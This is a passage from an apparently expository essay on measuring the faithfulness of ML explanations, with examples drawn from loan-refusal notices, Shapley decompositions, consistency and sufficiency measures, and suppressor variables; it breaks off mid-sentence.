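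ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained model is not the one the explanation describes, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose nearly every applicant with collateral also had a guarantor. A model retrained without the collateral column could use the guarantor column instead, even if the original model had ignored guarantors. The result would then mostly reflect the overlap between columns in the bank's records and show little about how the original model used them.

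Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a related fault in ROAR. Blurring an attribution map before scoring it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. This is probably because a blurred map removes solid patches, whose contents are harder to guess than those of scattered pixels. On bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained model 71 percent accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it 28 percent accurate, although neither removal used any information about the model.

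Another remedy is to train the model from the start to accept inputs with parts missing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this while training the language model RoBERTa to classify texts. In half of each training batch, they replaced a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a mask symbol, and they left the other half unchanged. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text on any of sixteen datasets. With every word masked, the model did about as well as always guessing the most common class, which is the best that can be expected without any words to go on. A normally trained model did worse.

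They could then test explanations on the model itself. They masked the words an explanation ranked highest, recomputed the explanation, masked more words, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking random words. To check whether masking had made the inputs unfamiliar to the model, they also compared its internal activations on these texts with its activations on randomly masked ones. This check can expose unfamiliar inputs, but it can't prove that inputs are familiar. Explanation methods that also work by masking words performed best, and on one set of film reviews a gradient-based method did worse than masking random words.

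This seems a better remedy than ROAR because the tested model can be the one in use. However, the developer has to build the model this way, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model. It also leaves open which words to mask together, and whether to mask the explanation's words or all the others.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues argue that those decisions depend on what the explanation is for, and they work through the case of American lenders' refusal notices. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets the rules for these notices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose model used the age of the applicant's car has to cite it, even if the applicant cannot see the connection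 with repaying a loan. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

The interpretation allows more than one method for selecting reasons. A lender can, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. In 2022 the Bureau issued guidance that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants equally accurate reasons. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains after a 2026 revision of Regulation B.

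Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The lender picks a reference profile that the model would approve. It then takes the difference between the two profiles' scores, where a higher score means a higher predicted risk of default, and divides that difference among the factors. With two factors, applicant values *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and reference values *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the first factor's share is

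½ [ *s*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) − *s*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) ] + ½ [ *s*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>) − *s*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>) ],

where *s* is the score. This is the effect of switching the first factor, averaged over both settings of the second. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference can change the reasons given for a refusal. For example, a refused applicant might have five years of credit history and high debt. If the reference is people who only just qualify, and they also average five years, her history explains none of the difference from them. If the reference has fifteen years, history may become the main reason. Nair and colleagues allow several references, and their own illustration uses a profile that is better than three-quarters of customers on each factor.

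Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notice favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her when it approved others, and where she fell short. The regulation's first method uses the same comparison. This is a good argument for a near-threshold reference, although the regulation's other method shows that the law doesn't require one. Checking that the shares add up doesn't help to choose between references. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum shows only that the lender has accounted for the comparison it chose. The shares also don't always identify what to tell the applicant, since a large share for "revolving credit" could reflect a high balance or a low limit.

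Choosing which factors to cite is harder when they work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the 4 into two shares of 2, so a notice with two reasons cites missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

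Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and they leave for later work whether the notice's purpose justifies how the procedure judges and combines the comparisons.

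The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. That purpose may require yet another test, because a regulator would want to know whether a model used an applicant's sex at all, even if changing it would not have altered the decision and its effect was not among the four largest.

### Whether one measure could be right

Earlier researchers often treated conflicts between measures as a sign that some of the measures were bad. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with four explanations of why a model classified "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME's explanation was the worst of the four by sufficiency, but the best by the share of words one must delete to flip the decision.

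To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues made 8,000 pairs of explanations for each model and dataset, with one explanation in each pair from an established method and the other made of random numbers. They counted how often each measure scored the established method higher. For one of their two models, comprehensiveness did so in 77 percent of pairs and sufficiency in 74 percent. A measure based only on whether deleting the top word changes the decision did so in 8 percent, mostly because deleting one word rarely changes it. They recommended always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

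Their test can expose a useless measure, but it assumes that established methods are more faithful than random numbers, and results from ROAR had already cast doubt on that for several methods used on images. The test is also little help in choosing between two serious candidates, such as A and B. The two recommended measures can themselves disagree, as the four-feature model shows.

Measures do sometimes err. Hooker and colleagues' worst possible ranking looked good without retraining, which means the measure had failed at its own task. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors occur, and that the choice of what replaces a removed feature may sometimes be a technical matter. But they argue that most of the differences among the eight measures arise because each is an exact test of a different claim.

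If faithfulness concerns the model's internal reasoning, all eight measures are imperfect proxies for it. Two programs that make the same loan decisions by different steps would get identical results on all eight. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the measures share a standard, which is whether the model's scores support the explanation's claim. But they considered only measures that use those scores, so the agreement is partly a result of their selection.

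For claims about behaviour, though, measurement error can't explain why the ranking of A and B reversed. The table covers every removal of one or two features, the altered inputs are all ordinary applications, and the arithmetic is exact. Anyone who thinks one of the two rankings is correct has to justify testing the removals that produce it. Single removals are the relevant test for an applicant who wonders whether she needed her guarantor, given that she also had collateral, and B is exactly right about those. B would mislead her if she is thinking of applying again with neither.

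## What an explanation must preserve about the model

What an explanation preserves about the model determines which questions a reader can answer with it. For example, Attribution B preserves the effects of removing single features but not pairs of features. The table lists five things an explanation could preserve, from least to most.

| What the explanation keeps | A question the reader can answer | A question that stays open |
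|---|---|---|
| The predicted label | Did the model approve her? | Was it a close decision? |
| The full scores | How far was she from the threshold? | Would a slightly different applicant get the same result? |
| Behaviour across a region of inputs | Would she still get the loan on £1,000 less? | Which features can make up for each other? |
| Joint effects of several features | Could she do without both collateral and a guarantor? | Which part of the program would a programmer have to edit? |
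| Internal steps | What happens if someone changes one step? | Does the rule suit the task and the data? |

The order is only rough. A complete record of the model's outputs across a region would include every joint effect there, but explanations usually summarise a region with a rule or a weighted sum, which can leave out these effects. An explanation can also trace the internal steps for one input, as Anthropic's researchers did for the Dallas question, without showing how the model handles any other input.

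### Matching labels, scores and regions

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies explanations that predict an image classifier's output from concepts such as "bed" and "pillow". It distinguishes three grades of faithfulness. An explanation meets the lowest grade if it picks the same class as the classifier on a set of test photographs, the middle grade if it reproduces the scores of all the classes on those photographs, and the highest if it reproduces all the scores on every possible image. The paper suggests the lowest grade for ordinary users and the middle one for developers looking for faults. It does not attempt the highest, because nobody can fit an explanation to every possible image.

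Explanations at the lower two grades described the same network very differently. In one setting, an explanation that matched the scores identified bedrooms mainly using bed, building and pillow, with building counting as evidence against a bedroom. An explanation that matched only the class relied on cap, buffet and saucepan. This is probably because many different weighted sums pick the right class, so matching the class does little to determine which concepts matter. Across six versions, which also differed in how they encoded the concepts, two explanations of the same type of scene typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts.

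Explanations that matched the network more closely were harder to read. When Ramaswamy and colleagues encoded each concept as present or absent, the average distance between the explanation's scores and the network's was 4.12 for a classifier of detailed scene types. When they let each concept take any numerical value, which people find harder to reason about, the distance fell to 2.20.

Preserving the model's behaviour across a region is harder still, because someone has to find out how far the explanation holds. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) proves that this can take a very large number of model runs. In the worst case, the true region could be any one of a large set of boxes (184,756 with 20 features), and each run rules out at most one of them.

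### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure how well an explanation carries over from one input to others. Suppose a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". *Consistency* requires every photograph that gets this explanation to get the same label. *Sufficiency* requires the same of every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". If *e*(*x*) is the explanation for input *x*, the two measures are

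consistency(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

sufficiency(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′ ),

where *f* gives the predicted label and *x*′ is a random input from the population on which people use the model. Averaging over *x* gives a score for the whole explanation method. High values are good for both, unlike the "sufficiency" of DeYoung and colleagues, where a low value is good.

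Suppose all eight applicants in the loan table are equally likely, and the bank sends "you have steady income" to everyone it approves and other reasons to everyone it refuses. The steady-income explanation has a consistency of 1, because all three people who receive it got the loan. Its sufficiency is 3/4, because it is also true of the applicant in row 4, whom the model refuses. "You have steady income and collateral" has a sufficiency of 1, because it is true only of the applicants in rows 1 and 2, both of whom the model approves.

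LIME can fail even on consistency when features act jointly. Dasgupta and colleagues built a model that outputs 1 when two numbers have the same sign, and used LIME to explain its predictions for (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5). The predictions differ, but LIME gave both the same explanation, with an importance of 0.44 for the second number and none for the first. Near each point, the second number's sign does determine the label, but the explanations omit the first number's role in determining which sign goes with which label.

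Sufficiency also requires a way to tell which inputs an explanation applies to. A rule specifies these inputs, but a list of importance numbers usually does not. *DISCRET* (2024) uses both measures to evaluate explanations of predicted treatment effects, but for this reason it reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

### The population and the sample

Both measures are probabilities over a population, so they can change while the model and the explanation stay the same. If only one in a hundred applicants with steady income lacked both collateral and a guarantor, the sufficiency of "you have steady income" would rise from 0.75 to 0.99. Dasgupta and colleagues observed a similar effect with a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. They split the records into a group that was about 90 percent lower earners and one that was nearly balanced.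 Of the four methods they compared, Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, was the most consistent in the first group (0.93) and SHAP in the second (0.89).

This dependence is reasonable if the reader wants to predict what the model will usually do. It doesn't much help the applicant in row 4, who is refused no matter how rare her situation is. Only a guarantee over all inputs, which logical explanations can give, would not depend on who applies.

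To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of *n* inputs. For each input, they find the others that share its explanation, or to which it applies, and count how many have the same prediction. An explanation with no match in the sample counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/*n* + ( Σ<sub>π</sub> *p*(π) e<sup>−(*n*−1)*q*(π)</sup> )²,

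where *p*(π) is the share of inputs that receive the explanation π, and *q*(π) is the share that count as matches for it. The second term is large when many explanations are rare. The sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of distinct explanations. When they used a decision tree with 2,048 end points as its own explanation, the true score was 1, but the estimate needed 4,300 records to reach even 0.9.

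A low estimate may therefore mean only that explanations rarely repeat. SHAP has perfect consistency because its values add up to the score minus a constant, so identical lists of values imply identical scores. But its estimated consistency on the census records was 0.02, because almost every list was unique. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95.

Sometimes no sample is large enough to distinguish a consistent explanation method from an inconsistent one. Given an unlimited supply of inputs, one method might give each input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. Another might pair up inputs with opposite predictions and give both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 1/2. A finite sample will almost surely contain no complete pair, so the two methods will look identical.

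### The most information in the fewest features

Sufficiency is easy to achieve with a long explanation, since a list of all three of the applicant's features has a sufficiency of 1. Methods based on information theory therefore limit the length. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, look for the *k* features with the highest *mutual information* with the model's output, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output. They prove that the best choice for an input *x* is the set *S* with the smallest average value of

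log( 1 / P(*Y* | *x*<sub>S</sub>) ),

where *Y* is the model's output and *x*<sub>S</sub> here means the values of the features in *S*. This is the length of the message one would need to tell the output to somebody who already knows those features. For the applicant in row 1, somebody who knows only about her income needs log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and somebody who knows only about her collateral needs a full bit. Somebody who knows about both needs nothing. Because the loan model always gives the same output for the same input, the probability in the formula is the same as the sufficiency of Dasgupta and colleagues (3/4 for income alone), so the two approaches favour the same features.

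Chen and colleagues' method can find features that matter only together. In one test on artificial data with ten features, the output depended on the product of two features, and neither was informative alone. The method was among the three best of six at identifying the pair. But even a correct pair doesn't show how the two features combine. For example, "income and collateral" could describe a model that requires both or one that accepts either.

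Real models have too many possible subsets of input features to compare, so one method trains one network to select features and another to predict the model's output from the selection. On film reviews averaging 231 words, the method chose ten words from each. The original model gave the same answer on those ten words as on the full review more than 90 percent of the time. People who saw only the ten words could infer the model's answer for 84 percent of reviews.

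Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, fix the acceptable error instead and look for the fewest features that achieve it. They keep the features in *S*, fill in the rest at random to get an altered input *y*, and compute the distortion

*D*(*S*) = E[ ½ ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) )² ].

The rate-distortion function *R*(ε) is the smallest number of features an explanation can keep with a distortion of at most ε. For the applicant in row 1, keeping no features gives a distortion of 5/16, keeping income gives 1/8, and keeping income and collateral gives 0. Thus *R*(0) = 2 and *R*(1/8) = 1. These values hold if each omitted feature is equally likely to be present or absent, and filling in the omitted features differently could change them.

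Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for finding the smallest set can guarantee an answer much better than listing every feature. They therefore use an approximation for neural networks. For a handwritten 6, their method highlighted the area near the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. On two sets of images, restoring the pixels it ranked highest brought the score back towards its original value faster than the other methods did, at least for the first pixels restored.

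### A bare label and a file of weights

Two useless explanations show what these definitions leave out. Suppose the bank explains every approval with "the model approved you" and every refusal with "the model refused you". This explanation has perfect consistency. It also passes both tests in *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019). The paper calls an explanation *valid* if one can predict the model's output from it, and *complete* if one cannot predict the output well from anything in the input that is independent of the explanation. It proves that, for yes-or-no outputs, a valid explanation is also complete. If one could recover the output both from the explanation and from something else, the two would share information and could not be independent.

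Wolf and colleagues allow an explanation to use the model's output as well as the input, so an explanation that only states the output label counts as valid and complete. Completeness here means only that the explanation includes all the information about the output, so it may still omit the reasons for that output. Dasgupta and colleagues' definition of sufficiency excludes label-only explanations because it requires that one can tell whether an explanation applies to an input without knowing the model's prediction. Methods that choose a subset of features exclude them by allowing only features in the explanation.

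At the other extreme, the bank could give applicants the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, together with the code that uses them. In principle, these preserve everything in the table at the start of this section. But if every applicant gets only this same file, its consistency is the chance that two random applicants get the same decision, which is 17/32 for the loan model. Adding each applicant's own record raises the consistency to 1, because anyone could then run the model on that record. Still, a person would learn nothing by reading the file.

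Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate how far the weights are beyond a human reader. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits each. Someone reading English without a break gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so the file would take 14 years. They also prove that this problem is not peculiar to weights. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to the correct output *y*, and *C*(*y* | *x*) the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Then, on average and ignoring small terms,

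−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*).

Anyone with a completely faithful explanation of a model can work out the model's probabilities and use them to specify the correct output *y* in about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) further bits. The explanation and those bits together form a program for *y*, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program for *y*. A model that performs well on a complex task therefore can't have a short, completely faithful explanation.

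The theorem puts no real limit on explanations of a single loan decision, because a program that prints "yes" is short however complicated the model is. It matters for models that write long texts, or when the explanation must also reproduce a network's internal values, which Suzuki and Wang would treat as part of the output. They conclude that regulators should expect explanations to be less than fully faithful. But as with Rao's theorem, the limit applies only to explanations that could replace the model, and a short explanation with weaker claims can still be true.

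### What the length limit should depend on

Chen and colleagues regard the number of features as "best left in the hands of the user", and Ramaswamy and colleagues allow 16 or 32 concepts because earlier research suggested that people can't reason with many more. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a measure that counts only the information an explanation adds to what the reader already knows, so someone who knows linear algebra may get a different explanation from someone who doesn't.

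Length is a crude measure of what a reader can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that encrypting a text makes its information unusable to someone who can't break the code, and decrypting it makes the information usable again. A model's weights are like an encrypted text in this respect, and tracing a circuit is one way to make some of their information usable. The choice of units also matters, since a hundred pixels may make up one ear. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) therefore lets explanations select parts of other representations of the input.

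A length limit based only on the reader would still be the same for decisions that need explanations of different lengths. Fully explaining the approval in row 1 takes two features, while "no steady income" is enough to explain the refusal in row 5. It seems better to set the acceptable error by what is at stake, then find the shortest explanation that meets it. Rao proves that fixing the length and fixing the error are two ways of describing the same trade-off. For a large network, the shortest adequate explanation may be longer than anyone can take in. The reader then has to accept a larger error or ask about less of the model, such as how it treats applicants with steady income, for whom the loan rule shortens to "collateral or a guarantor".

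## What an explanation must preserve about the task and its data

A true claim about a model may still not answer a person's question, because people often want to know about the world that the model's data came from. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, start from how people use explanations to check models, look for scientific discoveries and choose interventions. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis if the model relied on tissue that she also finds suspicious. A geneticist may look for unknown causes of a disease among the features a model relies on, and an intensive care doctor may look among them for a medication to change.

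Each of these uses depends on facts about how the data arise. The radiologist assumes that the highlighted tissue looks different in patients with cancer, and the geneticist assumes that the highlighted genes are associated with the disease. The doctor assumes that changing the medication would change the patient's chance of survival, not just the model's prediction of it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a description of the model alone, however accurate, does not contain these facts.

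### A feature that only cancels noise

A small example supports this conclusion. Let *Y* be the target the model has to predict. The model receives two features, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, where *X*<sub>2</sub> is statistically independent of *Y* and *X*<sub>1</sub> = *Y* − *X*<sub>2</sub>. For instance, *X*<sub>1</sub> could be an instrument's reading of *Y* reduced by a disturbance, and *X*<sub>2</sub> a second instrument's reading of the disturbance alone. The best model adds the two features, because *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y*. The table shows four equally likely cases.

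| Case | *Y* | *X*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub> = *Y* − *X*<sub>2</sub> | Output *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

*X*<sub>1</sub> is −2 in both case 1 and case 4, but *Y* differs, so the model needs *X*<sub>2</sub> to tell them apart. *X*<sub>2</sub> alone doesn't help predict *Y*, which is equally often 1 and −1 for either value of *X*<sub>2</sub>. Such a feature is called a *suppressor variable* because it is statistically unrelated to the target but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Age could be a suppressor in a model that diagnoses a disease from blood pressure. Even if the disease is equally common at all ages, normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading is more informative when combined with the patient's age.

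*X*<sub>2</sub> is important according to an ablation test. In case 1, where *X*<sub>1</sub> is −2, setting *X*<sub>2</sub> to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −2. Removing *X*<sub>2</sub> from every case also makes the model less accurate. An explanation that highlights *X*<sub>2</sub> will therefore score well on faithfulness measures that use ablation, even though *X*<sub>2</sub> carries no information about *Y*.

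The result is different if *X*<sub>2</sub> changes in the world. If somebody switches off the disturbance in case 1, *X*<sub>2</sub> becomes 0, but *X*<sub>1</sub> also changes, to 1 − 0 = 1, so the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on *X*<sub>2</sub> would not affect the model's output, which is true of this kind of change but not of a change to the input alone. The input alone changes if, for example, the second instrument breaks and reads 0 while the disturbance continues. The model then receives −2 and 0 and outputs −2. Neither kind of change affects *Y*.

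Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how easily a reader could misinterpret a suppressor. They simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the reading, but what a patient ate that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes. Under the simulation's assumptions, a patient with a reading of 135 and a carbohydrate intake of 60 has a 66 percent chance of diabetes. With the same reading and an intake of 100, the chance is 0.3 percent, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is correct when comparing patients with the same reading, but someone might conclude that large breakfasts prevent diabetes.

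### Importance only for informative features

A method has the *statistical association property* if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Writing *e*<sub>j</sub> for the importance of feature *X*<sub>j</sub>, this means

*e*<sub>j</sub> ≠ 0 ⇒ *X*<sub>j</sub> and *Y* are not independent.

Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary but not sufficient for checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions. For example, a symptom is associated with a disease, but treating the symptom may not affect the disease.

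Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which methods have the property in a slightly more general example. *X*<sub>1</sub> contains signal and noise, while *X*<sub>2</sub> contains only noise, with a correlation of *c* between the two noises. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the noise, the best linear model gives *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> weights in the ratio

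1 : −*c* · *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>.

The suppressor can therefore have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Most of the methods they studied gave it some importance.

| Method | What it measures for each feature | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes with the feature | Not zero |
| LIME | Weight in a simple sum fitted near the input | Not zero |
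| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a baseline to the input | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average effect over combinations of the other features | Not zero |
| Counterfactual | Change needed to reach the nearest input with another decision | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature between cases | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the feature, with the other features taking values from the whole dataset | Not zero |
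| M-plot | Average output among the cases that really have each value | Zero |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot's average varies | Zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | Zero |

Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, is easy to work out for the four cases. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means. The outputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0. *X*<sub>2</sub> has a mean of 2, so its distances are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1. They average 0. For *X*<sub>1</sub>, the distances are 0, 2, −2 and 0, and the products average 1. Pattern therefore gives *X*<sub>1</sub> an importance of 1 and *X*<sub>2</sub> an importance of 0, whereas the model's weights are 1 and 1. The zero does not depend on these particular numbers, since

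Cov(*X*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub>) = −Var(*X*<sub>2</sub>) + Var(*X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0.

A method with the statistical association property must give zero importance to features that matter only together. Suppose two features are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product (a corrected version of an example from Martin and Haufe). The two features together determine the target, but the method must give both zero because neither is associated with the target on its own. The property is therefore a poor requirement for a geneticist looking for genes that interact, even though such interactions are among the discoveries that Haufe and colleagues have in mind.

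*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gets around this in some cases by applying Pattern around a single input. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a weighted sum to the model, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that sum among nearby training cases. In one test, the target depended on the product of two signals, and a third feature recorded only the noise that affected both. LIME, gradients and a version of SHAP all gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The method compares features with the fitted sum because comparing them with the true target would explain the task instead of the model. It needs enough training cases close to the input, which may be hard to find when there are many features.

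Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations between features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on a two-feature example. Only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence on the best model.

### Tests on data with known answers

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) made 100 datasets of 1,000 tiny images each. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the two left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the two top corners. They scored each explanation method on how well it ranked the signal's pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and two permutation methods scored only about 0.6, while Pattern and FIRM came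 close to 1. Pattern's high score was to be expected, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and Pattern estimates that association on data like these. LIME's low score means that its weights are a poor guide to such associations, not that they misdescribe the classifier.

Explanation methods performed worse on harder images. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid Tetris-like shapes in noisy backgrounds and tested sixteen methods on three types of model. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random numbers or edge detectors, neither of which uses the model.

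A newer experiment should worry even readers who care only about the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. Some networks saw a watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, others saw it on half of each, and the rest never saw it. The first group learned to use the watermark. Their score for telling the animals apart (again, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

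The researchers applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark roughly doubled the importance the methods assigned to that area for all three groups of networks. Whether the test image had the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained only 2 to 3 percent, so a developer could hardly have used a heat map to tell which networks had learned the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues think the methods mainly respond to conspicuous parts of an image, since an edge detector produced similar maps.

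Some of that importance may be faithful, because a network that learns nothing about the class from a watermark may still have to compensate for it, and a watermark may confuse a network that has never seen one. But the first two groups relied on the watermark very differently, and the attributions barely reflected this. The result also casts doubt on a famous success from 2019, when researchers used one of these methods to find a photographer's watermark that revealed which pictures showed horses. The watermark may have stood out in the heat map simply because it was conspicuous.

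### True to the model or to the data

An explanation can give importance to a suppressor and still be faithful. "The output depends on *X*<sub>2</sub>" is a wholly faithful explanation of a model that computes *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub>. An engineer who took Pattern's score of zero for *X*<sub>2</sub> to mean that the model doesn't use it, and removed the second instrument, would ruin the model's predictions. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to discard unused features needs to know which ones the model uses, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. But they reject the assumption that this information can also be used to answer questions about the target.

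A similar dispute concerns how to fill in removed features. *Independent replacement* draws their values from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining features, while *conditional replacement* draws them only from cases that match the remaining features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two on a model that outputs *X*<sub>1</sub> and ignores *X*<sub>2</sub>. In the data, both features are 0 or both are 1, equally often. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. With independent replacement, the Shapley value of *X*<sub>1</sub> is ½ and that of *X*<sub>2</sub> is 0. With conditional replacement, each is ¼, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output.

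Janzing and colleagues regard the second answer as wrong, since the model never uses *X*<sub>2</sub>. They distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs. Only the inputs cause the output, so one can study an input's effect by changing it alone, even if the true features always change together. But the model may then have to score impossible cases, such as *X*<sub>1</sub> = 1 with *X*<sub>2</sub> = 0.

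Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with rankings from independent replacement than with those from conditional replacement. They also used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Conditional replacement found more of those 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes, including ones that the model had left out.

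The loan test favours independent replacement because it changes one input at a time, but a real applicant who pays off a debt will probably change several features at once. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more generally that being "true to the model" separates the model from the setting where people use it, which makes the model's effects on real populations harder to assess. Conditional replacement can also help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature. In another test by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index in a model that predicted deaths without using the index, because the index was correlated with features the model did use.

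Neither kind of replacement removes suppressors. In case 1 of the earlier table, the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the features' Shapley values must sum to 1. With two features, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the output when it comes first and when it comes second.

| Method | *X*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, independent replacement | 0 | 1 |
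| Shapley values, conditional replacement | ½ | ½ |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Independent replacement assigns all the credit to the suppressor, *X*<sub>2</sub>, because *X*<sub>1</sub> is at its average of −2 while *X*<sub>2</sub> is 1 above its own. Conditional replacement splits the credit, because neither value is informative about *Y* without the other. Pattern credits only *X*<sub>1</sub>, because it describes all four cases together and *X*<sub>1</sub> is the only feature associated with the output across them.

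Martin and Haufe propose using causal knowledge to solve the problem of suppressors. Their version of Shapley values measures how informative a feature would be if somebody had *set* the other features instead of observing them. If a laboratory could set a patient's glucose to 135, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would not help with the diagnosis. Breakfast then gets zero importance, while glucose keeps its own. Unlike Pattern, this approach can also give credit to features that matter only together. But it requires a diagram of what causes what, which usually can't be worked out from data alone. It is also hard to apply to photographs, where the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next.

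### From a user's need to a formal problem

Haufe and colleagues blame much of this confusion on the order in which researchers work. They often design a method first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's developers, for example, did not define which features would be the correct ones to highlight. Haufe and colleagues propose starting from the user instead:

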